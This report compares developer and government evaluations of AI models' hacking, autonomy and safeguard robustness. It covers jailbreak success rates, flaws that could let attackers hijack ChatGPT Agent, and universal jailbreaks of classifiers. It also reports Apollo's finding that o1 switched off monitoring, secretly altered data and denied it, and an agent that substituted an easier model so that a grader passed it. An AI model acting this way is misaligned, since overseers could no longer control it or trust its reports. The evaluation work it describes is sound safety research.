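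Chance could explain the whole disagreement, since neither result is significant. Several differences between the tests could also have favoured one model.

OpenAI attributes most of the gap to o1-preview being better at following instructions. The institutes had modified their agents to handle a related problem, o1's trouble with tools and formatting. OpenAI lists prompting and scaffolding among its general methods but does not describe similar changes for its hacking tasks. If o1 lost points at OpenAI because of how it handled instructions, and the institutes had fixed most of those failures, the ranking could reverse without any difference in hacking skill. This seems to me the best-supported explanation, because OpenAI and the institutes each observed part of it.

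The length of each attempt may also have mattered. On Cybench, o1 solved tasks no faster than the best reference models, but it kept solving more late in its 100 messages, when the others had mostly levelled off. OpenAI stopped each attempt after 60 rounds of tool use. In the earlier test, US AISI and UK AISI found that cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate by less than one percentage point. The same cut would probably have lowered o1's success rate more.

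The choice of tasks could also explain the reversed ranking. The three tasks that only o1 solved were all cryptography tasks, which require finding a mathematical weakness in an encryption scheme. A suite with fewer such tasks would have given o1 less of an advantage. OpenAI's suite also included cryptography, but OpenAI gives no breakdown by category.

The UK results give some support to this explanation. o1 beat the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 45% to 35% on Cybench, but Claude led by 90% to 79% on the UK institute's easier tasks. Both institutes had the early version of o1 and used the same basic agent loop, so model version cannot explain why their rankings differ. That leaves the tasks, smaller differences between the agents, and chance. o1 also had no clear lead over o1-preview on the UK tasks. The two tied on two of the UK institute's measures, and o1 solved no vulnerability task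 that every reference model had failed.

The model version could still explain part of the difference between OpenAI's results and the US institute's. OpenAI tested a near-final o1 with its safety training, and a model that refuses to hack will score badly. However, OpenAI does not mention refusals when it describes how o1 failed. It says o1 often had good ideas but carried them out poorly, stuck with a strategy that was not working, or missed a key insight.

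More overlap would have helped explain the reversal. Cybench is public, so OpenAI could have run both models on it with its own scaffold. If o1 had still come out ahead, the likely cause would have been the difference in tasks; if it had fallen behind, the likely cause would have been the scaffold or the model version.

The disagreement probably did not affect OpenAI's decision to rate o1 low risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI gave that rating because the model did not sufficiently advance the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities. Even the more favourable Cybench result fits the rating, because no model, including o1, solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

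### The UK institute's skill levels

The UK institute's scale ran from 0, for no security skills, to 6, for a well-resourced nation state. A "technical non-expert" (level 1) is someone like a software engineer who knows little about security. An "apprentice" (level 2) has one to three years of professional security experience, a "practitioner" (level 3) has three to ten, and an "expert" (level 4) is a veteran. Most of the 47 tasks were at level 1 or 2. Only two were at level 4, and none were higher.

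The next table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Model and report | Non-expert tasks | Apprentice tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, November | 52% | 0% |
| Older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November | 82% | 29% |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November | 90% | 36% |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, December | 90% | 46% |
| o1, December | 79% | 46% or 36% |

The last entry has two figures because the o1 report contradicts itself. Its summary gives 46% for both o1 and Claude on apprentice tasks, while its detailed results give 36% for o1 and 46% for Claude on 13 tasks. If each task is either solved or not, a score of 36% is impossible, since solving four tasks would give 31%, five 38% and six 46%. The detailed results also give 36% as o1's score on apprentice-level tasks in finding vulnerabilities, so someone may have copied that number into the wrong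 place. The summary's figure is more plausible, and it would mean o1 and Claude were tied.

Claude's 11-point lead over o1 on non-expert tasks is also uncertain. The November report counted 29 tasks at this level, so the lead amounts to about three tasks. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results changed by at least as much between the two reports, even though the model stayed the same. In December it solved three tasks it had failed in November, including one on a common type of database attack. The institute had found faults in its Python tool and its instructions during the first test, so better scaffolding may explain some of the change.

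Solving apprentice-level tasks does not show that a model could do an apprentice's job, and the institute warned that its tasks may not reflect the real work of people at each level. It also rated each task separately for every skill the task required. A model could fail a task rated for networking because it lacked another skill, which makes the scores for individual skills hard to interpret. The institute said it did not have enough time to find the upper limit of what o1 could do.

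### Private tasks and human help

Participants often publish their solutions after a hacking competition. If those solutions end up in a model's training data, the model may solve the task by reproducing the published answer. This problem, called contamination, could affect all of Cybench and the 15 public tasks in the UK suite. The UK institute kept its other 32 tasks private partly to reduce this risk.

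That let it compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on public and private tasks, which the US institute could not do with Cybench alone. The model did slightly worse on the private tasks. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would harder private tasks. The reviewers knew which tasks were public when they rated difficulty, and there were few tasks in each group. The institute concluded only that contamination probably did not account for its broad findings. The o1 report includes no such comparison.

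Private tasks have drawbacks too, because outsiders cannot inspect them for mistakes or run them on other models. Public tasks come with results from human competitors, which the institute used to help rate difficulty. Using both kinds offset some of the weaknesses of each.

The UK institute also examined how much human help Claude would need to finish tasks it had failed alone. On three tasks, staff put hints in the prompt, or followed the agent's work and corrected it when it got stuck. Claude sometimes identified the right weakness or made a correct plan, but it did not complete any of the tasks. This is useful evidence that the automated scores did not understate what Claude could do with a little help from a competent user, though three tasks are too few to settle the question. The institute did not have time for similar work on o1.

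### GPT-6 Astra: different tests with the same conclusion

By 2026, both developers and governments were testing much harder kinds of hacking. OpenAI had rated o1 Low for cybersecurity, but it rated GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026, Critical, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two conditions for that rating, and a model needs to meet only one of them:

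- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The UK institute published its own results for GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on December 1. It used a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), this range, called Zero Energy, represents a company network with a security-reviewed design and no deliberately planted way in.

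The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Irregular is a security company that tested the model for OpenAI.

| Tester | Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | SRE-Bench: working out how 262 compiled programs function, four attempts each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| OpenAI | Sandbox Bench: 22 software targets, nearly all with previously unknown flaws | 10 | 1 |
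| Irregular | FrontierCyber: 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 86 | 34 |
| Irregular | CyScenarioBench: 10 long attack scenarios | 9 | 6 |
| UK institute | Zero Energy: one simulated company network | All 11 completed runs | No runs |

This time the ranking is the same everywhere, and the gaps are too large to be due to chance. On FrontierCyber, the difference is more than five standard errors, even before accounting for both models having attempted the same challenges. With a lead this large, differences in scaffolding and task choice are unlikely to change the order.

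The tests also relate to different parts of OpenAI's definition. Most of OpenAI's work was about the first condition. Besides the tests in the table, its experts gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system and told it to find a way in, without offering any ideas. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the usual defences, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. The UK institute's test was closer to the second condition, since the model had to get through a whole network by a route that nobody had prepared for it.

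The institute said its results supported the Critical rating for both models (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). It built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range was therefore independent of OpenAI's tests, so the agreement between the two sets of results is stronger evidence than a rerun of OpenAI's tests would have been.

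The main remaining doubt is what counts as well defended. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. Zero Energy had stronger security than the institute's earlier ranges, but no security team tried to stop the attack, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so its results are weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the models.

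Zero Energy is also a single network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, good evidence that its true success rate there is above about 78% (a model with a 78% chance per run would succeed 12 times in a row only 5% of the time). But more runs on the same network cannot show how the model would do on a different one. Cybench had many more tasks, but they were small and each was much less like a real attack.

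OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, four days after the UK institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. A typical successful run took 15.4 hours, so testing even one network took a good part of the institute's four days with the model.

### How quickly the tests wear out

OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag tasks by the time it released GPT-6 Astra because they were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tasks to distinguish between them. Cybench and the UK institute's 47 tasks are almost certainly saturated too. The hardest Cybench task took the fastest human team about a day, and most of the UK tasks were meant for people with at most three years of experience. A model that can write a working attack on a current browser should solve nearly all of them. The 2024 scores are still useful for studying how testers come to disagree, but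 repeating the tests on a leading model today would reveal very little.

Some of the replacement tests are already nearly saturated too. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated this score. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from memory.

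The two government institutes also ran ExploitBench, for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model. Because the flaws are public, other models may remember them too, so the institutes' results could have the same problem as OpenAI's. OpenAI responded by building a private version from flaws disclosed after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. An institute that wanted to check the ExploitBench results would learn more from building a similar version than from rerunning the public one.

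Sharing a test can also help improve it. OpenAI found that the public grading software for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably detect whether a model had triggered the intended flaw. OpenAI corrected its own copy and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer so that other testers could benefit.

The UK institute's ranges have also quickly become too easy for the newest models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, and dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that no model had then completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. The institute spent five months building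 Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it the first time they were tested. Success rates on it no longer separate the two models, but time and cost still do. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

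## Software and AI development: different tasks with shared origins

Writing software is an ordinary and mostly harmless use of AI, but testers include it in dangerous capability evaluations because of what the skill could lead to. A model that was good at AI research might speed up the development of its successors. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which this produces many years of progress in months. US AISI and UK AISI saw the rapid pace of AI development as already a central problem for the science of AI safety. OpenAI was also concerned that people could use models that act without supervision for large-scale misuse that adapts to attempts to stop it.

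The institutes and the developers did not publish scores on any of the same tasks in this domain. But many of their tasks and scoring methods came from the same few organisations, so the tests were less independent than they looked.

### MLAgentBench and its scale

The US institute used nine of the 13 tasks in MLAgentBench, leaving out four that had little or no usable starter code. In one task, the agent trains a model to identify marine wildlife in undersea photographs. In another, it has to make a language model produce text faster without changing the output.

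A capture-the-flag task is either solved or not, but these results can be better or worse by degrees, and each task has its own unit, such as accuracy or speed. The institute converted them all to one scale:

score = (agent's result − baseline) / (best human result − baseline)

The baseline is the result from the starter code or from a simple method, such as always predicting the same value. The best human result comes from a public leaderboard. If the baseline is 60% accurate and the best human entry is 90% accurate, an agent that reaches 75% accuracy scores 50%. An agent scores 0% if it does worse than the baseline or fails to submit. For tasks without a leaderboard, the institute used the highest possible result as the top of the scale, which is a harder standard. An average score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that an agent performed half as well as the best human.

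The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 57% in the November report, and o1 averaged 48% in the December one. Most of that gap disappeared when the institute reran Claude in December and its score fell to 49%.

| Model | November, nine tasks | November, eight tasks | December, eight tasks | December, best of ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 58% | 49% | 73% |
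| Older Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 44% | 30% | 62% |
| o1-preview | – | – | 49% | 78% |
| o1 | – | – | 48% | 81% |

The November scores in the eight-task column are recalculated without the task on house prices. US AISI and UK AISI describe the December test as covering nine tasks, but their results list only eight, omitting house prices, and the averages match those eight. Leaving out that task barely changes the November scores, so it does not explain the drop.

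The time limit is a more likely cause. In November, each attempt could use 60 messages and, in principle, up to ten hours of computing, though most finished within four hours. In December, the institute allowed 100 messages but only two hours of running time for tools. Claude's scores fell most, by 18 to 26 points, on the two image tasks, where training models can be slow, and on a task on forecasting Parkinson's disease. Chance may also have contributed. On Cybench, where the message limit stayed the same, rerunning Claude changed its score by only one task.

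Under the December conditions, Claude and o1 were level. Taking the best of ten attempts on each task put o1 ahead, though the standard error for Claude's 73% was 9 points. This method slightly overstates performance because it uses the same data to choose the best attempt and to score it.

METR saw a similar effect on its own AI research tasks. The talk *METR Updates & Research Directions* describes splitting an agent's eight hours into 30-minute attempts and keeping the best result. This raised scores a lot and helped the upgraded Claude more than the older one, whereas in the US institute's test the older Claude gained more from repeated attempts. How much repetition helps seems to depend on the tasks and the time allowed as well as on the model.

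### The UK institute's task families

The UK institute grouped its tasks into families, each a set of variations on one task that tests a single skill. It sorted them by how long an experienced person would need, from five minutes to 20 hours. The software families included repairing broken Linux servers, building a small web service, and writing a fake version of Anthropic's programming interface that steals users' access keys.

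Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 66% of attempts at software tasks in November and 67% in December. In the December software tests, o1 scored 50%. Both models scored 2% on machine learning tasks that month. On general reasoning, o1 scored 57% and Claude about 50%.

Claude's two software scores are close partly by coincidence. On the six families the institute used both times, Claude's average rose from 66% to 75%. A seventh family, added in December, brought the average back down because Claude scored only 21% on it. In that family, the agent must make sure that a program writes a particular value to a file after the agent has been shut down, while an opponent may be trying to stop it.

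The 17-point gap between Claude and o1 also needs some unpacking. Every family counts equally, whether it has one task or a thousand, so each contributes a seventh of its own gap to the total:

- Bugged Tools asks the agent to use tools that may be faulty, and to notice when they are. Claude scored 72% and o1 24%, which accounts for about 7 of the 17 points.
- The fake programming interface was a single task that each model tried ten times. Claude succeeded six times and o1 three times, which accounts for another 4 points.

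o1-preview had scored 73% on Bugged Tools. It is unlikely that o1 was really so much worse than its predecessor at spotting faulty tools. The early version's trouble with calling tools probably lowered its score here. The UK institute had also looked for faults in its agent by running practice tasks on Claude and GPT-4o, which may have favoured Claude.

### The developers' coding and research tests

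Anthropic's autonomy evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used tasks such as submitting a code change that passes a set of tests, but Anthropic did not report a score. It did report results for similar work in its general capability section, where Claude solved 78% of the problems in an internal coding test, up from 64% for the older version, and 49.0% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem and has to write a fix. The fix counts if it passes the project's own tests, which the model cannot see. OpenAI created the benchmark by having people check tasks from an earlier one, SWE-bench, some of which had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes.

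OpenAI reported 40.9% for o1, but the two developers ran the benchmark differently. Claude could run its code and revise it before submitting. o1 did not support tools for running code or editing files, so OpenAI used an open-source scaffold called Agentless to compensate. OpenAI also gave o1 five tries at each problem and averaged only those that produced a fix that could be tested. If four tries produced no testable fix and the fifth worked, the problem counted as fully solved. This may have raised o1's score slightly.

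OpenAI ran three other tests for autonomy:

- **Interview questions.** These were 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems based on OpenAI's interviews for research engineers. Leading models did very well on them. OpenAI noted that the questions take about an hour, while real machine learning research takes from a month to more than a year.
- **Agentic tasks.** These covered steps towards a model acquiring resources, such as renting a powerful processor from a cloud company or setting up a server to run another AI model. No model completed any of the main tasks. The automatic grader sometimes passed o1, but people who read the transcripts found that major parts were missing. In several runs, the agent had substituted an easier model for the one it was supposed to set up.
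- **MLE-bench.** OpenAI built this from 75 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build machine learning models. The agent usually has 24 hours per competition, and the score is the share in which it would have won at least a bronze medal. With ten attempts, o1-preview reached 37% and o1 was 13 points lower.

The next table shows what each percentage measures.

| Tester | Test | What the percentage means | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
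| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US institute | MLAgentBench | Average progress from the baseline to the best human result | 57%, then 49% | 48% |
| UK institute | Software task families | Average success rate on a single attempt | 66%, then 67% | 50% |
| Both developers | SWE-bench Verified | Average success rate at fixing real code | 49.0% | 40.9% |
| Anthropic | Internal coding test | Share of problems where the solution passed every test | 78% | – |
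| OpenAI | MLE-bench | Share of competitions with a medal in at least one of ten attempts | – | 24% |

Percentages in different rows are not comparable. MLAgentBench and MLE-bench both judge agents against people's results on machine learning problems, but only MLAgentBench gives partial credit. An agent that got halfway from the baseline to the best human result in every competition would score 50% by MLAgentBench's method, but could score 0% by MLE-bench's if halfway was never good enough for a medal.

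Rankings within each test are easier to compare, and OpenAI and the institutes agreed on these, unlike on hacking. o1 had no clear lead over o1-preview on SWE-bench Verified (where o1-preview scored 41.3%), MLE-bench, MLAgentBench or the UK software tasks. OpenAI rated o1 low risk for autonomy, and the institutes' results don't conflict with that rating.

### METR's tasks and OpenAI's scoring

In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI credit METR with 11 of the 16 UK task families they list, including eight from METR's private collection. METR had also timed people on many of the tasks, and UK AISI used those times to rate difficulty. Bugged Tools came from OpenAI. US AISI wrote its own 0% to 100% scale but took the idea from another OpenAI evaluation, which had scored MLAgentBench relative to human results. Anthropic's most prominent coding score also came from tasks that OpenAI had checked.

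METR also tested both models itself, though Anthropic gives no results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI reports that METR's o1 agent, with the adapted scaffold, performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR did not treat this as the limit of what o1 could do, partly because about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious.

At that share, if a model failed half of its attempts and fixing the spurious failures turned them all into successes, its success rate would rise from 50% to 85%. The real gain would be smaller, because some of those attempts would then fail for another reason. o1 also succeeded on a task in which the agent has to work out the hidden rules of an environment by experimenting. No public model had solved that task in METR's tests.

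METR's later *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet above the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomous tasks, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 level with the older Claude. The UK institute's shorter tasks gave a similar order, with 58% for the upgraded Claude, 55% for o1 and 46% for the older Claude. But more than half of those task families came from METR, so the two results are not independent.

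METR's tasks have needed corrections. When METR first published its resources for testing autonomy, it described them as an early draft and expected many bugs. METR (2026) later removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its suite and changed the definitions of 40 more. It generally made such changes because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on, or scored incorrectly. Some of the tasks that the UK institute borrowed may have had the same problems.

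Testers now also share software. The US institute had already adapted MLAgentBench to Inspect, the UK institute's open-source framework for running evaluations. METR used its own framework, Vivaria, until it also moved to Inspect. A common framework makes it easier for testers to run each other's tasks, but a bug in it could affect every tester.

### Autonomy and AI research tests in 2025 and 2026

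By November 2025, Anthropic was testing for a much more specific danger than general coding skill. Its threshold for Claude Opus 4.5 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. According to Anthropic, the tests included the harder part of SWE-bench Verified and AI research tasks such as training a language model, building a compiler and applying reinforcement learning to a four-legged robot.

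Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could rule out this ability from the tests alone, so Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the model for coding. None of them thought it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. Anthropic expected models to soon be able to solve every short, well-defined task that human experts can. Nearly all of the 2024 tests consisted of such tasks, so their scores would be of little use for assessing a leading model today.

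Anthropic raised the threshold again in 2026. It considered whether Claude Sonnet 5 could automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic concluded that it could not, largely because Sonnet 5 did worse on every automated evaluation than Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already judged to be below the threshold. The institutes also used reference models in 2024, but not to decide whether a model had reached a threshold. SWE-bench now appears only among the general capability results.

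There is less evidence that governments repeat this work. Anthropic lists the UK institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 under alignment and CAISI's under biology, but lists no government tests under autonomy. METR does most of the outside autonomy testing that developers and testers describe. METR (2025) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025, and also tested Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

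METR runs tasks on OpenAI's models and, since its assessment of GPT-5, has also considered how likely a new model, or one expected soon, is to cause a catastrophic loss of human control. Its 2026 revision included 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. These longer tasks are closer to the kind of work that Anthropic's short tests could no longer assess and that its staff survey was meant to cover.

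## Tests that only one side ran or could run

Tests in biology, hacking and software measure what a model can do, while safeguard tests measure whether people can get it to do harmful things that its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic and both institutes ran safeguard tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic published figures only for ordinary prompts, while the institutes published figures for deliberate attacks. The joint report on o1 has no safeguard tests, and neither joint report covers persuasion, nuclear weapons or deception. The institutes could have run tests in some of these areas but didn't, and in others one side lacked the access or the knowledge.

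### Safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic tested refusals on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The upgraded Claude refused 89.2% of the toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for the older version, so it failed to refuse three times as many. It wrongly refused 5.3% of the harmless prompts, down from 11.0%. Anthropic's red-teamers found the upgraded model slightly less harmful overall than the older one.

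The institutes used plainly malicious requests, with and without jailbreaks. In the US institute's test, an automated grader scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers scored 1. With each of four jailbreaks, all based on publicly known techniques, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5, a weakness that Anthropic's refusal rates did not show.

The UK institute measured how often the model complied with requests from HarmBench, from a private set of questions about crime, and from a set of harmful tasks for agents. The table gives the share of requests that the model complied with at least once under three known attacks.

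| Attack | Requests | Tries per request | Older Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | HarmBench | 1 | 98.7% | 77.8% |
| First | Crime questions | 1 | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| Second | HarmBench | 5 | 35.7% | 60.7% |
| Third | A different set | 20 | 53% | 19% |

The upgraded model resisted the first and third attacks better than the older version did and the second one worse, so a tester with only one of these attacks could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the safeguards had improved. The first comparison may also overstate the improvement, because UK AISI had developed that attack against the older version. US AISI and UK AISI warn that an attack may score lower on another model only because it transfers imperfectly.

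With five tries per request, the first attack got the upgraded Claude to answer 97.8% of the HarmBench requests and 85.3% of the crime questions. If every crime question had the same 71.8% chance of success on each try, five tries would have worked on about 99.8% of them, so the model must have refused some questions fairly consistently. The report lists 46 crime questions for this test, but the set may have been smaller, because 29 out of 34 gives 85.3% and no whole number out of 46 does. On the agent tasks, the upgraded Claude complied 12.9% of the time without an attack and 84.4% with one.

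The US institute partly repeated the UK institute's work, using the UK's first attack on the same three HarmBench categories. But the UK institute counted any answer that gave relevant help, without checking its accuracy, so its 77.8% could have included many vague answers. The US institute graded answers for detail, and its scores suggest that a good share of them were useful. The second scoring method therefore added information that repeating the first would not have.

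Neither institute tuned an attack to the upgraded model, so people with more time would probably have done better. The tests also left out defences outside the model, such as banning accounts.

### Safeguards on o1

The institutes tested a version of o1 that lacked some of the safety measures planned for release, so its refusals would have shown little about those of the public model.

OpenAI tested o1 against four sets of jailbreaks and found it much more resistant than GPT-4o. Outside testers could not have collected one of those sets without OpenAI's help, because it came from real use of ChatGPT. In Gray Swan's public jailbreaking contest, however, about 6% of attempts to get harmful text from o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the higher rate to o1's longer and more detailed answers once someone got past its refusals.

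The contest's 6% and the UK institute's 77.8% are not comparable because the contest counted every submitted attempt, including failed experiments, while the institute used an attack it already knew was effective.

### Weaknesses the institutes found in 2025

In 2025, the institutes tested safeguards over longer periods, and the companies fixed weaknesses during the testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Under certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

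CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but red-teamed the released version, so the flaws it found were probably already in the product the public was using. A test that ended at release would have missed them. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but it kept working and produced a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

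The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing product settings, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of its filters.

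Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several kinds of weakness the institutes found, including universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. Anthropic patched some weaknesses and improved its detection of others. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the safeguards because a patch would have left related weaknesses in place.

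A second safeguard test can be useful even if it examines the same things as the first. Two teams may get different results from the same filter, as with expert red-teaming in biology, and the developer can fix the weaknesses each team finds.

The number of fixes doesn't show how safe the result is. Both accounts come from the companies, and neither gives attack success rates before and after the repairs. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that once OpenAI had fixed what the red-teamers found, it was unclear how hard it would be to find more. The best public evidence is the UK institute's view, as reported by OpenAI, that by the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that monitoring would probably have led to a ban. The time a new team needed to find a jailbreak would be a better measure.

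The testers also had advantages that real attackers lack. OpenAI turned off account bans for the UK institute and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Some of the weaknesses would have been much harder to find without that help. In 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledged that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences.

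### Persuasion, nuclear weapons and deception

OpenAI rated o1 medium risk in two of its four categories, CBRN and persuasion, and low risk in the other two, hacking and autonomy. The institutes published the most about the two areas OpenAI rated low, and nothing about persuasion.

OpenAI ran four persuasion tests on o1. One used posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Human raters found o1's replies more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply roughly 80% to 90% of the time. OpenAI did not consider this clearly superhuman, which it defined as above the 95th percentile. In a test with short political messages, people preferred the research version of o1 to GPT-4o only 47.1% of the time. The institutes could have run tests like these. OpenAI had released one of the four, a simulated game in which one model tries to talk another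 into handing over money.

Important parts of the subject of nuclear weapons are secret. OpenAI had nine experts hold 42 conversations with the research version of o1. They rated 32 low risk and 10 medium, after further review of four first rated high. OpenAI also used 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and 87 harder ones on topics such as sabotage and improvised devices. o1 scored 70% on the harder set. OpenAI concluded that the safety-trained o1 could not meaningfully help someone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon.

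OpenAI used no classified information, which it said limited its ability to assess some steps in weapons development. A comprehensive test would need the US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

Anthropic reports in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. Since February 2024 it has worked with the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the tests and gives Anthropic only high-level results and guidance. Anthropic uses the results and guidance to develop safeguards but does not publish them. This arrangement avoids duplication, but nobody outside the government can check the tests for mistakes.

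Apollo Research tested o1 for deception by telling it to pursue a goal strongly, then letting it discover that its developer or user wanted something else. o1 tried to switch off what it took to be a monitoring system in 5% of runs, and secretly altered data to serve its own goal in 19%. When questioned, it nearly always denied what it had done or made up an explanation. Apollo thought catastrophic harm was unlikely because o1 did not seem capable enough as an agent, although Apollo's tests were not designed to measure that ability. The institutes' software tests were closer to measuring it, so their results would have helped readers judge Apollo's conclusion.

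Only OpenAI could check o1's reasoning for deception, because it kept that reasoning private and Apollo could not see it. OpenAI used a monitor to check the reasoning behind about 100,000 responses, and the monitor flagged 0.17% of the responses as deceptive. It is unclear which model this result covers, because the system card attributes the flagged responses to o1 in one place and to o1-preview in another.

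### Government expertise and classified testing

Governments can bring secret knowledge about weapons and the people who might use them to their tests. Anthropic needed some of this knowledge to assess Claude Opus 4.5. One of its thresholds is whether a model could help a country with a second-tier biological weapons programme reach the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.5 could not, but was less sure than it wanted to be. It had only a limited understanding of who might attempt this and which abilities would matter, and more biology questions would not have fixed that. The gap was partly due to restrictions on access to information.

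Specialists can also help with tests that contain no secrets. For the o1 report, staff from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency read records of the models' attempts at Cybench's public hacking tasks. US AISI and UK AISI asked them how difficult and realistic the tasks were, and how the models' strengths and weaknesses might carry over to real attacks. A developer can run Cybench as well as a government can, but it may not employ people who see real attacks by hostile states.

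The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing and national security, advised the UK institute on its private set of 115 questions about crime, suggesting new questions and better wording for existing ones. The institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on only part of this set, with questions on subjects such as fraud, illegal sales, and harm to oneself or others.

The May 2026 agreements between CAISI and developers make it easier to use secret material. The government can't send classified test questions to a model running on a company's ordinary servers, so it needs a secure place to run the model. NIST writes that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) states that the models will undergo such testing. NIST's wording is more cautious, and it is more reliable because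 NIST announced the agreements. It shows that classified tests are possible, but not that every model will go through one. NIST also does not say how many of CAISI's 40 or more completed evaluations took place in classified settings.

Experts from across the government give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. This extends what the two security agencies did for o1, when they reviewed the results of a single test.

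### Models without safeguards

Governments also depend on developers for models with safeguards reduced or removed. Nextgov reports that CAISI studies these versions to understand what the models can do without those restrictions.

These unprotected versions also improve safeguard tests. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more willing, so a compliant answer may be useless. In 2024, the UK institute checked for this with harmless graduate-level science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60.6% without the first attack and 60.1% with it, so the attack did not seem to reduce the model's capability. But harmless questions are only a substitute for harmful ones. Testers can instead give harmful requests to an unprotected model and compare its answers with those a jailbreak produces. Anthropic says the unprotected versions it supplied in 2025 allowed more precise scoring of harmful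 answers.

Tests on an unprotected model don't measure how well the public version resists misuse, so testers need both versions to estimate the risk to the public.

### The UK institute's alignment tests

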